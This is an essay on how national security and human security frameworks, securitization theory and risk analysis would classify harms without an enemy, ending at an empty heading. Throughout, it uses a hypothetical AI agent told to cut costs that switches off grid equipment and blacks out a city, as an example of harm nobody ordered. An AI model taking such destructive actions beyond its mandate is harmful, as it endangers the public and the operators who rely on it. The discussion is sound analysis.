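# Artificial intelligence in national security and human security: is it a non-human threat?

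## How the idea of security widened from the state to people

National security is the protection of a state, its territory and its institutions, traditionally against organised violence. Human security is the protection of individual people against severe and widespread dangers to their lives, livelihoods and dignity. Both ideas took shape before governments had much reason to worry about artificial intelligence (AI), but officials and scholars now use both to discuss what AI might do. Neither is easy to apply to AI, because some of the harm that people fear from it would not come from an enemy.

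A power station can stop working for different reasons. If another state hits it with a missile, there is an attacker with a weapon and a purpose, and the government can defend itself, retaliate or negotiate. If a drought dries up the river that cools the station, the blackout may last just as long, but there is nobody to retaliate against. A third possibility is that the operator tells an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools, to cut costs, and the agent switches off equipment the grid needs. Nobody ordered this damage, but it also differs from the drought because engineers built the agent, a company connected it to the controls, and the agent selected which equipment to switch off.

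Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. If an intruder had instructed the agent to black out the city, that would be misuse, and the comparison with the missile would hold fairly well. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The power station case would be loss of control only if the operator tried to halt the agent and failed. If someone could disconnect the agent within a minute, the blackout would be an accident.

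Whether security policy covers the agent's blackout depends on what the policy aims to protect, which scholars call the referent object, and on what it counts as a threat. Both have changed considerably since the early 1980s.

### The traditional meaning of national security

For most of the Cold War, security meant the military security of the state. *New Security Thinking*, a review of the North American literature (Florini and Simmons, 1998), traces this to the dominance of Realism, the school of thought in which states are the actors that matter in world politics.

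Krause and Williams (1996), in *Broadening the Agenda of Security Studies*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the focus on the state. People cannot be secure without some authority to keep order, so citizens look to their state. No such authority exists between states, so nothing prevents one from using violence to destroy or enslave another. Each state must therefore look after itself first, even where cooperation would serve it better in the long run. On this reasoning, the safety of citizens depends on the safety of their state, and danger comes from those outside it.

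Stephen Walt, a prominent defender of this approach, defined security studies in 1991 as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". This definition clearly covers the missile. It covers the drought only if the drought starts a war over water, and the agent's blackout only if a foreign state arranged it.

The narrow meaning affected policy. Florini and Simmons point out that the US National Security Council dealt largely with military issues, and that Washington distributed development aid largely for geopolitical reasons. They add that people often confuse "security" with whatever "deserves allocation of the state's time, attention, and money". Arguments about what counts as security are therefore partly arguments about budgets, which is one reason advocates of other causes have wanted to use the word.

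### Widening and deepening

The concept of security has changed in two separate ways that are easily confused. Widening, which Krause and Williams call broadening, adds new kinds of danger, such as economic collapse, environmental damage, human rights violations or migration. Deepening adds new referent objects, meaning things to be protected, such as individuals, regions or the whole world. Either can happen without the other. A government that treats a banking crisis as a national security matter has widened the concept but may still aim to protect only the state. A campaigner who wants to protect villagers from their own army has deepened it, even though the danger is still military.

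The American political scientist Richard Ullman made an early and much-cited case for widening in "Redefining Security", an article of 1983 in the journal *International Security*. Florini and Simmons reproduce his definition of a threat to national security. It is "an action or sequence of events" that meets one of two conditions:

- it threatens a drastic fall, within a fairly short time, in the quality of life of a state's inhabitants; or
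- it threatens to reduce significantly the choices open to the government, or to private persons, groups and companies within the state.

Ullman had in mind resources becoming scarce as populations and living standards rose, the strain that growing cities put on fragile governments in poor countries, and pressure to migrate.

The opening words of Ullman's definition matter most for a danger without an enemy, because a sequence of events can occur without anyone intending it. A drought can meet the first condition if it is severe and quick enough, and so can the agent's blackout. The condition depends on the size and speed of the harm, not on intent. A slow loss of jobs to automation would therefore probably fail it, however many people it hurt. A state's dependence on AI systems it could not replace might meet the second condition. Ullman also deepened the concept a little by counting the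 lives of inhabitants and the freedom of private bodies alongside the position of the government.

Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, published *People, States and Fear* in the same year and revised it in 1991. He examined security at the level of the individual, the state and the international system, and extended it from the military sector to the political, economic, ecological and societal sectors. The first edition was subtitled *The National Security Problem in International Relations*. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver found a tension between that subtitle and the title. The first edition left open whether individuals and the international system have a security of their own or are only the surroundings in which national security has to work. In the second edition, Buzan gave priority to the state, while insisting that nobody can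 understand national security by looking at the state alone. He had added several sectors to the concept of security but had done much less to extend it to levels other than the state.

Buzan also had an explanation, which Wæver highlights, for why military threats long took priority. They emerge "very swiftly", they come with "a sense of outrage at unfair play", and a conqueror can impose its will on a defeated state. If economic or political methods can overturn a political order in the same way, they are security problems too. A threat can be swift and severe without an enemy, but outrage at unfair play requires somebody to have broken the rules, and nobody is to blame for a drought. After the agent's blackout, people would presumably be angry at the company.

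So many more proposals of this sort appeared after the end of the Cold War that Baldwin, in *The concept of security* (1997), called the redefinition of security "something of a cottage industry". Krause and Williams report that traditional scholars objected that a wider field would lose its focus and methods and become incoherent and of little practical use. Walt also thought the alternatives were politically irresponsible. Krause and Williams, critics of the traditional approach, reply that it rests on its own political choices about whose safety counts and who provides it. Its defenders therefore cannot use it as a neutral standard for judging other approaches.

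Ullman later retreated partway from his broad definition. In a 1995 passage that Florini and Simmons quote, he called war a distinct problem and classed environmental degradation and urban violence as threats to well-being. He wrote that speaking of national security where a state's "organs of violence" are unlikely to be part of the solution "accomplishes nothing except obfuscation". He had earlier defined threats by the harm they cause, but now he judged them by whether armed force could help. By that test, the agent's blackout is a national security problem only if armed force would be of some use against it, and an engineer with access to the controls would probably help more than a soldier.

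### The Human Development Report of 1994

The best-known step in deepening the idea of security came from a development agency, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Most histories of human security begin with its annual report for 1994, the *Human Development Report 1994*, which gave a chapter to the subject. The report criticised the habit of treating security as the defence of territory, of national interests abroad, or of the world against nuclear war, which it said overlooked ordinary people. For many of them, security meant protection from disease, hunger, unemployment, crime, social conflict, political repression and environmental hazards. UNDP's summary says the new concept equates security "with people rather than territories, with development rather than arms".

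Human security had two components, freedom from fear and freedom from want, and UNDP presented them as a return to the origins of the United Nations. In 1945 the US secretary of state had told his government, in a report on the founding conference in San Francisco, that peace had to be won on a security front, where victory meant freedom from fear, and on an economic and social front, where victory meant freedom from want. In UNDP's view, later practice had favoured freedom from fear over freedom from want.

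The 1994 report covered chronic threats, such as hunger and repression, and sudden disruptions of daily life at home, at work or in the community. It sorted most of them into seven categories.

| Category | What people need | Dangers in the 1994 report |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | An assured basic income, from work or a public safety net | Unemployment, precarious jobs, inflation |
| Food | Physical and economic access to basic food at all times | Poor distribution, lack of purchasing power |
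| Health | Protection from disease, and access to care | Infectious disease, polluted water, complications of childbirth |
| Environmental | A healthy physical environment | Water scarcity, air pollution, loss of productive land, sudden catastrophes |
| Personal | Safety from physical violence | Torture, war, crime, abuse of women and children, suicide, traffic accidents |
| Community | Membership of a group that offers identity and support | Ethnic conflict, oppressive customs, the withering of traditional cultures |
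| Political | A society that honours basic human rights | State repression, political imprisonment, disappearances |

Some of these dangers have a culprit and others do not. In the political category, the culprit is often the state that national security is meant to protect. UNDP acknowledged that human security can be lost through wrong policy choices, the forces of nature, or a combination of the two.

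Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although the supply of grain per head was 9% higher than in 1941. A wartime boom had raised food prices, speculation and panic buying raised them further, and rural labourers could no longer afford to eat. The colonial government did nothing to stop the hoarding. On this account, many people contributed to the famine, even if none of them intended it.

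The 1994 report also covers accidents with machinery. Among disasters from 1967 to 1991 that killed at least ten people or affected at least 100, floods were the most frequent, with 1,358 incidents, followed by accidents, with 1,284. Under environmental security, UNDP named the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the 1986 explosion of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. Under personal security, it put road deaths in South Africa in 1993 at 10,000, three times the number of deaths from political violence. These are the closest precedents in the report for the agent's blackout, because machines that people built and operated killed others without anyone having planned it. The comparison is imperfect because a lorry or a chemical plant does not choose what to do.

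UNDP expected that in the twenty-first century "the actions of millions of people" would endanger human security more than "aggression by a few nations". The report listed six such threats: overly rapid population growth, unequal economic opportunities within and between countries, excessive migration, environmental damage, drug production and smuggling, and cross-border terrorism.

UNDP distinguished attacks by states from all other threats, but it listed intended and unintended harm together. The list covered terrorists, who intend harm and can adapt to defences against it, as well as people who degrade the environment through emissions and land clearance without intending harm. An AI agent that disabled a hospital's computers would therefore come under health security whether a criminal had directed it, a careless employee had misconfigured it, or nobody could explain what it had done.

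UNDP held that force could not bring about human security and that early prevention was easier and cheaper than later intervention. It estimated the cost of HIV and AIDS in the 1980s at roughly $240 billion, and argued that even a few billion dollars spent on primary health care and family planning education could have helped contain the disease.

### What UN member states agreed in 2012

Critics can object that a list of threats running from inflation to torture leaves nothing out, and later definitions were meant to set a threshold. *Human Security*, a textbook chapter, quotes the 2003 definition from the Commission on Human Security, an international panel. Under that definition, the aim is to protect "the vital core of all human lives" from threats that are both critical (severe) and pervasive (widespread).

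Governments agreed on their own wording nine years later. They had promised at the 2005 World Summit to discuss and define human security, and on 10 September 2012 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 66/290, *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012), without a vote. In it, member states agreed that human security is an approach to help them identify and address "widespread and cross-cutting challenges to the survival, livelihood and dignity of their people". They kept freedom from fear and freedom from want, and called for responses that centre on people, suit the local context and aim at prevention.

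Much of the rest of the UN General Assembly's text sets limits on human security. Human security does not entail "the threat or the use of force or coercive measures". It is distinct from the responsibility to protect, the doctrine under which other states may intervene when a government fails to protect its population from mass atrocities. National governments keep the primary role, outsiders help at their request, and states take on no additional legal obligations. UNDP had called for a transition from national to human security, but the General Assembly declared that human security "does not replace State security".

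The common understanding does not require an enemy. A widespread failure of AI systems that deprived people of their livelihoods could fall within it, whoever or whatever caused the failure. The practical effect is modest, because the resolution gives a government a reason to prepare for such a failure and a basis for asking others to help, but does not oblige anyone to prepare or help.

### Securitization

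Most of these definitions treat security as a condition that people or states have or lack. Wæver asked instead what happens when somebody in authority calls an issue a security issue. He compared this to promising, betting or naming a ship, which philosophers of language call speech acts because saying the words performs the act. A representative of the state who says "security" moves the issue into a special area of politics and claims the right to use whatever means are necessary to block the danger. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures.

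The theory has five parts, which the drought can illustrate. Suppose a minister tells parliament that the country will not survive the summer unless the army takes over the reservoirs. The minister is the securitizing actor, the person who makes the claim. The country is the referent object, the thing whose survival is said to be at stake, and the drought is the existential threat. The army's takeover is the exceptional measure, which the normal rules would not allow. Parliament and the public are the audience. The minister has securitized the drought if they agree, but has only attempted to if they refer the matter to the water board.

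In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde added the role of the audience in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

An issue can be securitized without an enemy. Wæver accepted non-military threats as security problems if they involved urgency, a claim to extraordinary means, and a danger to the state's ability to govern itself. He was much less willing to extend the concept from the state to individuals, because he thought individual security could come to mean everything politically desirable.

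The theory describes what people claim and accept as threats, not how dangerous those things are. A government can securitize something harmless while neglecting something deadly. A president's speech calling AI an existential threat is evidence of an attempt at securitization, but judging whether AI is such a threat requires other evidence.

Wæver also doubted that more talk of security was always an improvement. Because the word has long been associated with defence and the state, people who hear it think of a threat to be repelled, mainly by the state, and power holders can use it for their own ends. After the agent's blackout, a government could declare a national security emergency and claim the right to take over the grid, instead of calling the blackout an engineering failure, which would require it to send inspectors and wait for their findings.

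## What each framework assumes about a threat

After the agent's blackout, one government might declare a national security emergency while another sends inspectors, because they have different ideas of what a threat is. The table compares the assumptions of the strict national security tradition with those of human security.

| Assumption | National security, strict sense | Human security |
|---|---|---|
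| What policy protects | The state, its territory and its institutions | Individual people, their lives, livelihoods and dignity |
| Where danger comes from | Mainly other states and armed groups | Any source, including disease, accidents and a person's own government |
| Whether intent matters | A threat requires it | A danger counts with or without it |
| What makes a danger serious | The enemy's capability and intent | How badly and how widely it harms people |
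| Who responds | Armed forces, intelligence services, diplomats | Governments first, with health, relief and development agencies |
| With what | Defence, deterrence, retaliation, negotiation | Prevention and protection, without force |

The national security column describes the strictest version of the tradition, which is narrower than Ullman's 1983 definition. The human security column follows UNDP's 1994 report and the wording that UN member states agreed on in 2012.

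Who responds to a threat can affect which dangers officials see. In *Making Sense of Security*, the legal scholar Heath (2021) contrasts two US documents from 2015. The White House's National Security Strategy linked climate change to armed conflict, natural disasters, refugee flows and economic damage, while a Department of Defense report concentrated on conflicts abroad, requests for military help with relief work, and rising seas around military bases. Heath also identifies four approaches behind officials' use of the word "security", which differ sharply in whom they empower. A defence ministry and a health ministry could both call the blackout a security matter and plan for it quite differently.

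### Capability and intent

In the strict tradition, a foreign power is a threat if it can do harm and means to. J. David Singer, an American political scientist, turned this idea into a formula in a 1958 article on the arms race:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough writes in *The origin of threat assessment* that a rule she had known as a defence analyst comes from Singer's article, and that people in defence still use it.

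Suppose an analyst scores capability and intent from 0 to 10 and multiplies the two. One neighbouring state has a large army and is mildly hostile, so it scores 9 × 2 = 18. Another has a small army but badly wants the border province, so it scores 3 × 8 = 24. An ally has the strongest forces but no wish to attack, so it scores 10 × 0 = 0, and its score stays at zero however many weapons it adds. This fits experience, since French nuclear weapons do not alarm Belgium.

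Because the threat score is capability multiplied by intent, a government can reduce the threat by lowering either. Halving the hostile neighbour's capability or its intent cuts its score from 24 to 12. Disarmament lowers capability, while deterrence and diplomacy target intent. According to Greenhough, Singer proposed reducing capability by having states transfer weapons to UN custody instead of dismantling them. She adds that the Cold War threat eventually fell to zero because the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the intent. That account is slightly oversimplified, since Russia kept thousands of warheads and its later invasion of Ukraine shows that intent can return while the weapons remain.

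The scores also look more exact than they are. If the analyst used a scale from 1 to 10, the ally would score 10 instead of 0, and no state could score 0. The conclusion that a threat can vanish depends on assuming that intent can be wholly absent.

Singer's formula measures perceived threat, which may differ greatly from the real danger. Barracks and missile silos are visible, but intent is largely a guess, and a government that estimates zero intent will perceive no threat even on the eve of an invasion. Oren (2025), in *How leaders perceive security dangers*, argues that existing accounts treat leaders as processors of information and neglect how they experience a danger as it unfolds. Singer's formula has the same weakness because it relies on estimates of capability and intent made at a single moment. It also has no term for the target, so a city whose hospitals have backup generators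 gets the same score as one whose hospitals don't.

Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, so any danger without hostile intent scores zero. A drought that shuts down a power station has no intent, and neither did the Chernobyl reactor, whose fallout spread to other countries. If an AI agent also has no hostile intent, a blackout it causes scores zero even if half the country loses power. Singer was writing about armed states, and the zero can be read as "not hostile" rather than "harmless", but analysts then need another method to assess droughts, reactors and software.

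### Harm to people as the test

Human security defines a threat by harm to people rather than by hostility, which is why UNDP could list intended and unintended dangers together. Intent may still matter to the police or a court, but an official can decide whether people are in danger without establishing it.

A drawback of this approach is that a great many things harm people. In a 2001 article in the journal *International Security*, the political scientist Roland Paris objected that definitions of human security were so broad and vague that they gave policymakers little help in choosing between competing goals and scholars little idea of what to study. If hunger, torture, pollution and the loss of a traditional culture are all security threats, the label does not help a minister who can pay for only one programme decide which to choose. Paris suspected that the vagueness was useful to the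 campaign for human security, because it held together a coalition of medium-sized states, development agencies and charities that wanted different things.

Some scholars had already tried to shorten the list. Paris replied that they also had to explain why the values they kept mattered more than the ones they left off.

Taylor Owen proposed in *Security Dialogue* in 2004 that human security be limited by the severity of a threat rather than its cause. He saw no difference in principle between a death from a flood and a death from a gun, and his definition would not permanently include or exclude any category of danger. A disease, a flood or a civil war would become a matter of human security once it was critical and pervasive enough to endanger the vital core of people's lives. Below that threshold, the ordinary institutions of health, development or policing would deal with it.

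A threshold deals well with part of Paris's objection. Human security no longer covers everything bad that can happen to a person, and what it leaves out does not depend on a scholar's preference for one kind of danger. A short power cut would fall below the threshold, while a blackout that closed hospitals across a region for weeks would probably be above it.

It is less clear that a threshold sets priorities. UNDP's figures for South Africa in 1993 were 10,000 deaths on the roads and roughly 3,300 from political violence. A threshold of 1,000 deaths a year would include both dangers without showing which to tackle first. If the threshold were 5,000, it would include only the roads, even though the country was a year away from its first democratic election. Many people would find that result perverse, because the violence endangered the election as well as killing people. Owen did not propose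 a number of deaths, but anyone who sets a threshold has to decide how to compare a death with a lost livelihood or a lost vote.

Any fixed threshold also draws an arbitrary line between disasters of nearly the same size. In *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, Rickli and Vllasi (2025) raise this objection to a definition of catastrophic risk that starts at 100 million deaths, asking whether a disaster that kills 99 million no longer qualifies.

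Even a well-chosen severity threshold doesn't settle what to do about all the threats above it. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required* (2024), Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, imagines a government considering emergency powers. It judges exceptional measures to be the best option in ten cases but has the resources for only five. Floyd suggests trying less harmful measures first, because they may deal with some of the dangers, and their failure is evidence about the others. This helps to reduce the number of cases, but it requires information about which remedies work, which a severity threshold doesn't provide.

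Owen's reply therefore answers the charge that human security means everything, but only partly answers the one that it cannot set priorities. National security has a similar difficulty. Baldwin argued in 1997 that security is one goal among many, and that each further amount of it is worth less than the last. A defence ministry cannot decide between another submarine and another hospital by ranking its enemies.

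The threshold also works better for harm that is already happening than for harm that might happen. If officials count only actual deaths, they will prepare too late for a pandemic. Almost any danger will meet the threshold if they count every death they can imagine, so they need some estimate of how likely those deaths are.

### Threats with and without intent

If officials stop asking about intent, they can lose information they need to respond. A bomber may switch targets when guards appear, and a company that pollutes a river may stop when a regulator orders it to, but a river in flood will do neither. Floyd's work offers a way to record where a danger comes from without requiring intent for it to count as a threat.

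Floyd's book *The Morality of Security* (2019) sets out a theory of when exceptional security measures are morally justified, modelled on the just war tradition. Wæver's theory describes how people come to accept something as a threat, but Floyd wants to judge whether they were right to act on it. In *Symposium introduction*, she explains that exceptional measures require an objective existential threat, meaning a sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of the thing to be protected. A threat counts as objective if the best available evidence supports it, because a government cannot wait for hindsight.

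Floyd (2019), in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, divides threats by their origin:

- An agent-intended threat is one that somebody deliberately directs at another person, group or institution, such as a terrorist bombing.
- An agent-caused threat is a side effect of what people do, such as climate change.
- An agent-lacking threat does not originate from human agents, such as an asteroid on course for Earth.

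Agent-caused threats arise in two ways. People may be oblivious, not realising that their actions, often in combination, endanger others, or they may be guilty of harmful neglect, failing to guard against harm they could have foreseen. Floyd illustrates the test of foreseeability with an example from the philosopher David Miller. Someone who fires an air rifle among trees and wounds a walker is responsible even if he sincerely believed nobody was there, because a reasonable person knows that trees can hide people. By the same test, a factory owner in 1850 could plead ignorance of what coal smoke would do to the climate, but an oil company today could not.

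The operator in the blackout example would also fall under agent-caused threats. The operator was negligent if a reasonable engineer would have expected that an agent told to cut costs would switch off something important, and oblivious if nobody could have expected it.

The categories are easier to define than to apply. In the symposium on Floyd's book, the criminologist Ian Loader gives flooding and pandemics as examples of agent-lacking threats. Notes of a talk by Floyd (2021), in *The Morality of Security*, list COVID-19, migration and the climate emergency as agent-caused, but her 2024 chapter gives infectious diseases carried by insects or other animals as an example of an agent-lacking threat. These positions are compatible if they refer to different points in the chain of causes. People don't design a typical virus, but they carry it onto aircraft, and a government may have let its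 stock of masks run down. Similarly, a flood can result from both natural rainfall and a neglected dam. Many disasters have both kinds of cause, and the category depends partly on which cause the analyst is trying to change.

Floyd uses the division to work out when a government has run out of gentler options. When a threat is intended or results from neglect, somebody might still change course, so the government always has something else to try. When no such person exists, it should be easier to agree that the gentler options are exhausted. As evidence, Floyd contrasts the international response to the 2004 tsunami and the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015 with the failure to respond to atrocities in Syria. The comparison is suggestive but weak because, as one of the article's reviewers pointed out, acting in Syria would have taken far more lives, money and political capital. Floyd accepts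 that this must have influenced the decision.

Floyd is more convincing when she says that governments already take exceptional measures without an enemy. In an interview with E-International Relations, she cites individual states' responses to COVID-19 as proof that such measures are not reserved for terrorism and other intended threats. The description of her later book, *The Duty to Secure*, notes, however, that two of the best-known international commitments cover only a narrow range of threats: Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one ally is an attack on all, and the responsibility to protect.

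Floyd's view of what deserves protection also lies between the two frameworks in the table. States, ecosystems and non-human species can all qualify, but their value comes from what they do for human beings. A state qualifies only if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs and respects the needs of outsiders. Floyd counts a liberal democracy as existentially threatened if domestic forces are trying to turn it into a dictatorship, even though its territory and population would remain. On this view, a government can defend state institutions for the sake of the people who depend on them, but a regime that starves its citizens cannot cite its own survival to justify emergency powers.

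### Risk instead of threat

Another response to the problem of intent is to assess risks instead of threats. A risk is a possible future harm, which analysts describe by its likelihood, severity and causes. Rickli and Vllasi, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argue that security policy has already moved in this direction. Analysts used to look for actors, usually states, with the capability and intention to do harm. Rickli and Vllasi think this is no longer enough because many more groups and individuals can now do serious damage, technologies and infrastructures depend on one another, and some of the resulting dangers are hard to foresee.

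Some of their examples support this better than others. Al-Qaeda, Islamic State's use of social media, and online organised crime make the analyst's list of enemies much longer, but every enemy on it still has capabilities and intentions, so Singer's formula could in principle apply to them all.

Accidents are a more serious problem for the formula, because identifying more enemies does not help anyone prepare for them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike caused what Rickli and Vllasi call the largest IT outage in history, costing Fortune 500 companies more than $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike had an enormous capability to disrupt its customers but no intention of doing so. Rickli and Vllasi also point to "flash crashes", in which automated trading programs make share prices plunge within minutes, as a guide to what might happen if autonomous systems were involved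 in a crisis between nuclear powers.

Rickli and Vllasi judge the severity of a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), its intensity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. Scope and intensity are close to the "pervasive" and "critical" of human security, but Owen's threshold did not include probability.

The simplest risk formula multiplies probability by impact. Threat and risk are not interchangeable, although Greenhough concludes that they more or less are because this formula resembles Singer's. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a faulty software update will black out a city at a cost of $500 million, and a 0.1% chance of a missile strike that would cost $4 billion. The expected losses are $10 million a year for the update and $4 million for the missile, so by this measure the update deserves more attention. In Singer's formula the update scores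 zero, however often it happens, because nobody intends the harm. Intent still matters in the risk calculation, since a hostile neighbour makes a missile strike more probable, but it is one cause of harm among several.

One weakness of this method is that the 2% is hard to estimate. Insurers can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of records, but there are few records for a technology that changes every few months. Rickli and Vllasi recommend scenario exercises, studies of how failures spread through networks, and Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model thousands of times with varying inputs. Somebody still has to choose the range of those inputs, and although a simulation can show what follows from that guess, it doesn't make the guess more accurate.

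Adversaries can adapt to defences. An engineer who halves the chance of a faulty update can rely on that reduction until the system changes, but guards who halve the chance of sabotage at one power station may only send the saboteurs to another. An analyst who treats sabotage like bad weather will overestimate what the guards have achieved, which is a good reason to ask about intent wherever it might be present.

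Rickli and Vllasi also want to classify risks by their effect on an entity's functions instead of by death counts. They define an existential risk as one that undermines the functions an entity needs to survive, much as a person must eat, drink, breathe and sleep. A catastrophic risk disrupts its key functions without ending them. The distinction is not very sharp, because they also say that losing key functions would lead to collapse. Their practical advice is clearer. An organisation should identify the functions it cannot do without and make sure it can absorb a shock and keep performing them. For example, having generators makes a hospital better prepared for a missile, a drought or an AI agent.

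Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, examined the political side of this change in a 2012 article on climate change. He distinguished securitization from what he called "riskification". A politician who securitizes an issue points to a direct cause of harm and demands exceptional measures to defend something against it. A politician who riskifies an issue points to the conditions that make harm possible and proposes lasting changes to what needs protection, to make it less vulnerable.

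The minister who sent the army to the reservoirs was securitizing the drought. Suppose the minister had instead presented a twenty-year programme to repair leaking pipes, limit the water farms can take from rivers, and build power stations that need less cooling. The minister would still be treating water as a matter of the country's long-term safety, with precautions that go beyond a usual repair budget, but without naming an enemy or suspending the normal rules.

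Mark Rhinard and co-authors drew a similar distinction in 2024, in work on how countries adapt to climate change, between threat-based securitization, risk-based securitization and normal politics. In the drought example, the army at the reservoirs is threat-based, the twenty-year programme is risk-based, and a water board setting next year's charges is normal politics. Researchers who sort political texts about AI into the language of threat and the language of risk rely on much the same distinction.

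The border between risk-based securitization and normal politics is the hardest to draw, because governments routinely make long-term plans for roads and pensions that nobody calls security. Floyd would class the twenty-year water programme as normal politics. In her 2024 chapter, she reserves "securitization" for exceptional measures and uses "politicization" for measures that rely on ordinary law and do not involve the military or the traditional security services. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects what a government has to justify. If the programme counts as security policy, people can ask whether water deserves that status and who gains power from it, whereas they will mostly ask what an ordinary programme costs.

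The two approaches also differ in when their measures end. Floyd holds that a government must withdraw exceptional measures once it has neutralised the threat that justified them, so the army should leave the reservoirs when the rain returns. A risk, however, hardly ever falls to zero. A rule that power companies must keep manual controls in case an AI agent fails would have no obvious end date, and parliament would have to decide from time to time whether it was still worth the money.

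## Environmental change and pandemics as threats without an enemy

Long before AI agents existed, governments had to decide how to treat dangers that nobody intends. In the 1980s, environmentalists, scholars and some politicians began to argue that pollution, deforestation and a warming climate should count as security matters. Critics replied that the label would do more harm than good, and COVID-19 revived the debate. This debate is the main precedent for calling something a threat when nobody is attacking.

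*Threats Without Enemies* (Prins, 1993) collected essays by the diplomat Crispin Tickell, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, the then Prince of Wales and others. The dangers it covered included storms, droughts, mass emigration, the thinning ozone layer, global warming and the old nuclear reactors of the former Soviet Union. Nobody creates such threats deliberately, and the usual military responses rarely suit them, so the book called for new methods and institutions. The reactors stand out on this list because they had owners, operators and a government that could have shut them down, which shows that people can be responsible for a threat even when there is no enemy.

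### Actorless threats

In a 2020 essay for Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, Cullen Hendrix and Morgan Bazilian called climate change and pandemics "actorless threats". American strategy, they wrote, aims to identify, deter or compel other armed actors, which requires an adversary. A satellite can find a missile battery, and the prospect of retaliation may stop its owner from firing, but a virus sends no orders that could be intercepted and cannot be deterred by threats.

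Hendrix and Bazilian described three mismatches between these dangers and the American security apparatus. One was that military tools such as the nuclear arsenal, the Fifth Fleet and the Navy's special forces were of little use against a pandemic or wildfires. By the time they wrote, COVID-19 had killed more than 200,000 Americans and fires had burned across the western states. If North Korea or Islamic State had done this, Washington would have punished the attack and tried to deter the next one.

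Threats without an enemy can also differ from attacks in pace. Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 galvanised the public at once, while slow problems do their damage through many small losses. Climate change follows this slow pattern, but COVID-19 largely did not. As Bazilian, Goldthau and Westphal (2021) acknowledge in *Actorless Threats*, the virus spread round the world in weeks and months, whereas changes in sea ice or drought take decades.

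The last mismatch is that the Environmental Protection Agency and the departments that manage forest fires on public land rarely attend national security meetings.

Hendrix and Bazilian made six proposals:

- give actorless threats clear priority in foreign policy, intelligence work and the missions of the armed forces;
- retrain staff and change budgets accordingly;
- redirect technology development and deployments, with less patrolling of oil-producing regions;
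- set up routine procedures for security agencies to work with environmental and health officials;
- rely more on international cooperation; and
- plan further ahead, for flexibility and resilience.

They accepted that framing these issues mainly as security carries risks, but argued that securitizing an issue does not mean militarizing it. In their view, the label should bring civilian agencies into the discussion. But their own first proposal adds climate change and disease to the missions of the armed forces, so the two are harder to separate than they suggest. They also endorsed a call to make "zeroing out the coronavirus" the strategic goal, with economic recovery subordinate to it, which is how governments talk about defeating an enemy. Suppression saved many lives in countries such as New Zealand until vaccines arrived, but China, which kept the goal longest, abandoned it in December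 2022.

Bazilian and his later co-authors explained more clearly what "actorless" means. They described these threats as man-made, with a long chain of causes that is hard to trace and effects that may appear far away or generations later. Many people contribute to the danger, but a threat of force would persuade no one to call it off. They also pointed out that a military operation has a chain of command and established ways to staff and fund it, while a local council fighting a wildfire may have none of these. They wanted security strategies to focus on governing risks and making institutions resilient, which is close to the change from threat to risk that Corry and others describe.

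### Deudney's case against the link

Thirty years earlier Daniel Deudney, then a researcher at Princeton University, had considered much the same mismatch and concluded that environmentalists should leave national security alone. He made the argument in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and, more briefly, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. Ullman and others had proposed wider definitions of security, and Congress had just adopted a $200 million plan to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. Deudney thought environmental damage was extremely serious. He accepted that war harms the environment, as the defoliation of Vietnam had shown, but most environmental damage has nothing to do with war. He argued that calling such damage a national security threat would be useful only if it resembled organised violence, and he found four differences between them.

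- The threats are of different types. Violence and environmental damage can both kill, but so can disease, ageing and accidents, which people do not usually call security threats. After an earthquake they speak of a natural disaster. If everything that lowers well-being is a security threat, the term loses its use in analysis.
- The scope and source are different. Few environmental problems afflict a single nation, and often the people who cause the damage live in the same country as the people who suffer from it. Nothing about the causes, the harms or the solutions is distinctively national.
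- The degree of intention is different. States mobilise organisations, buy weapons and wage war with fairly definite aims. Environmental damage is mostly a side effect of other activities, with a limited exception for armies that alter the environment on purpose.
- The organisations that respond are different. Citizens delegate defence to secretive, hierarchical and centralised bodies whose staff train to kill and destroy. Environmental repair involves everyone, because house building, farming, waste treatment and factory design all have to change.

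Deudney knew that many people used the language of security simply to create urgency, but he doubted that the urgency would last. A mobilised public wants a crisis resolved and soon loses patience, while environmental damage calls for permanent changes in behaviour. He also argued that crash programmes tend to be bad policy, citing the costly synthetic fuels scheme and complicated price controls in the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s.

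His more serious warning was about nationalism. The emotions that national security arouses come from war, and war divides people into friends and foes. In environmental matters, he wrote, the enemy is "we" and not "they". Someone who thinks in terms of national security will still look for a foreign culprit. Americans might be more eager to condemn deforestation in Brazil than to restore the forests they had been felling for centuries. Tension between countries would rise, agreements would become harder to reach, and problems at home would get less attention. In an extreme case, a government could use a neighbour's pollution to justify intervention.

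Deudney offered this as a prediction, and later events give it some support. *Destabilizing the environment–conflict thesis* (Barnett, 2000) found that the 1997 US national security strategy treated environmental threats largely as coming from abroad, although the United States then emitted more greenhouse gases than any other country. During the pandemic, the European Union tried to override part of its agreement with Britain on Northern Ireland to control vaccine exports. Bazilian and colleagues cite this as zero-sum thinking about a problem that called for a joint response. Neither example proves that the word "security" was to blame, since governments also put their own citizens first in trade.

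### Dyer's reply, and which differences survive

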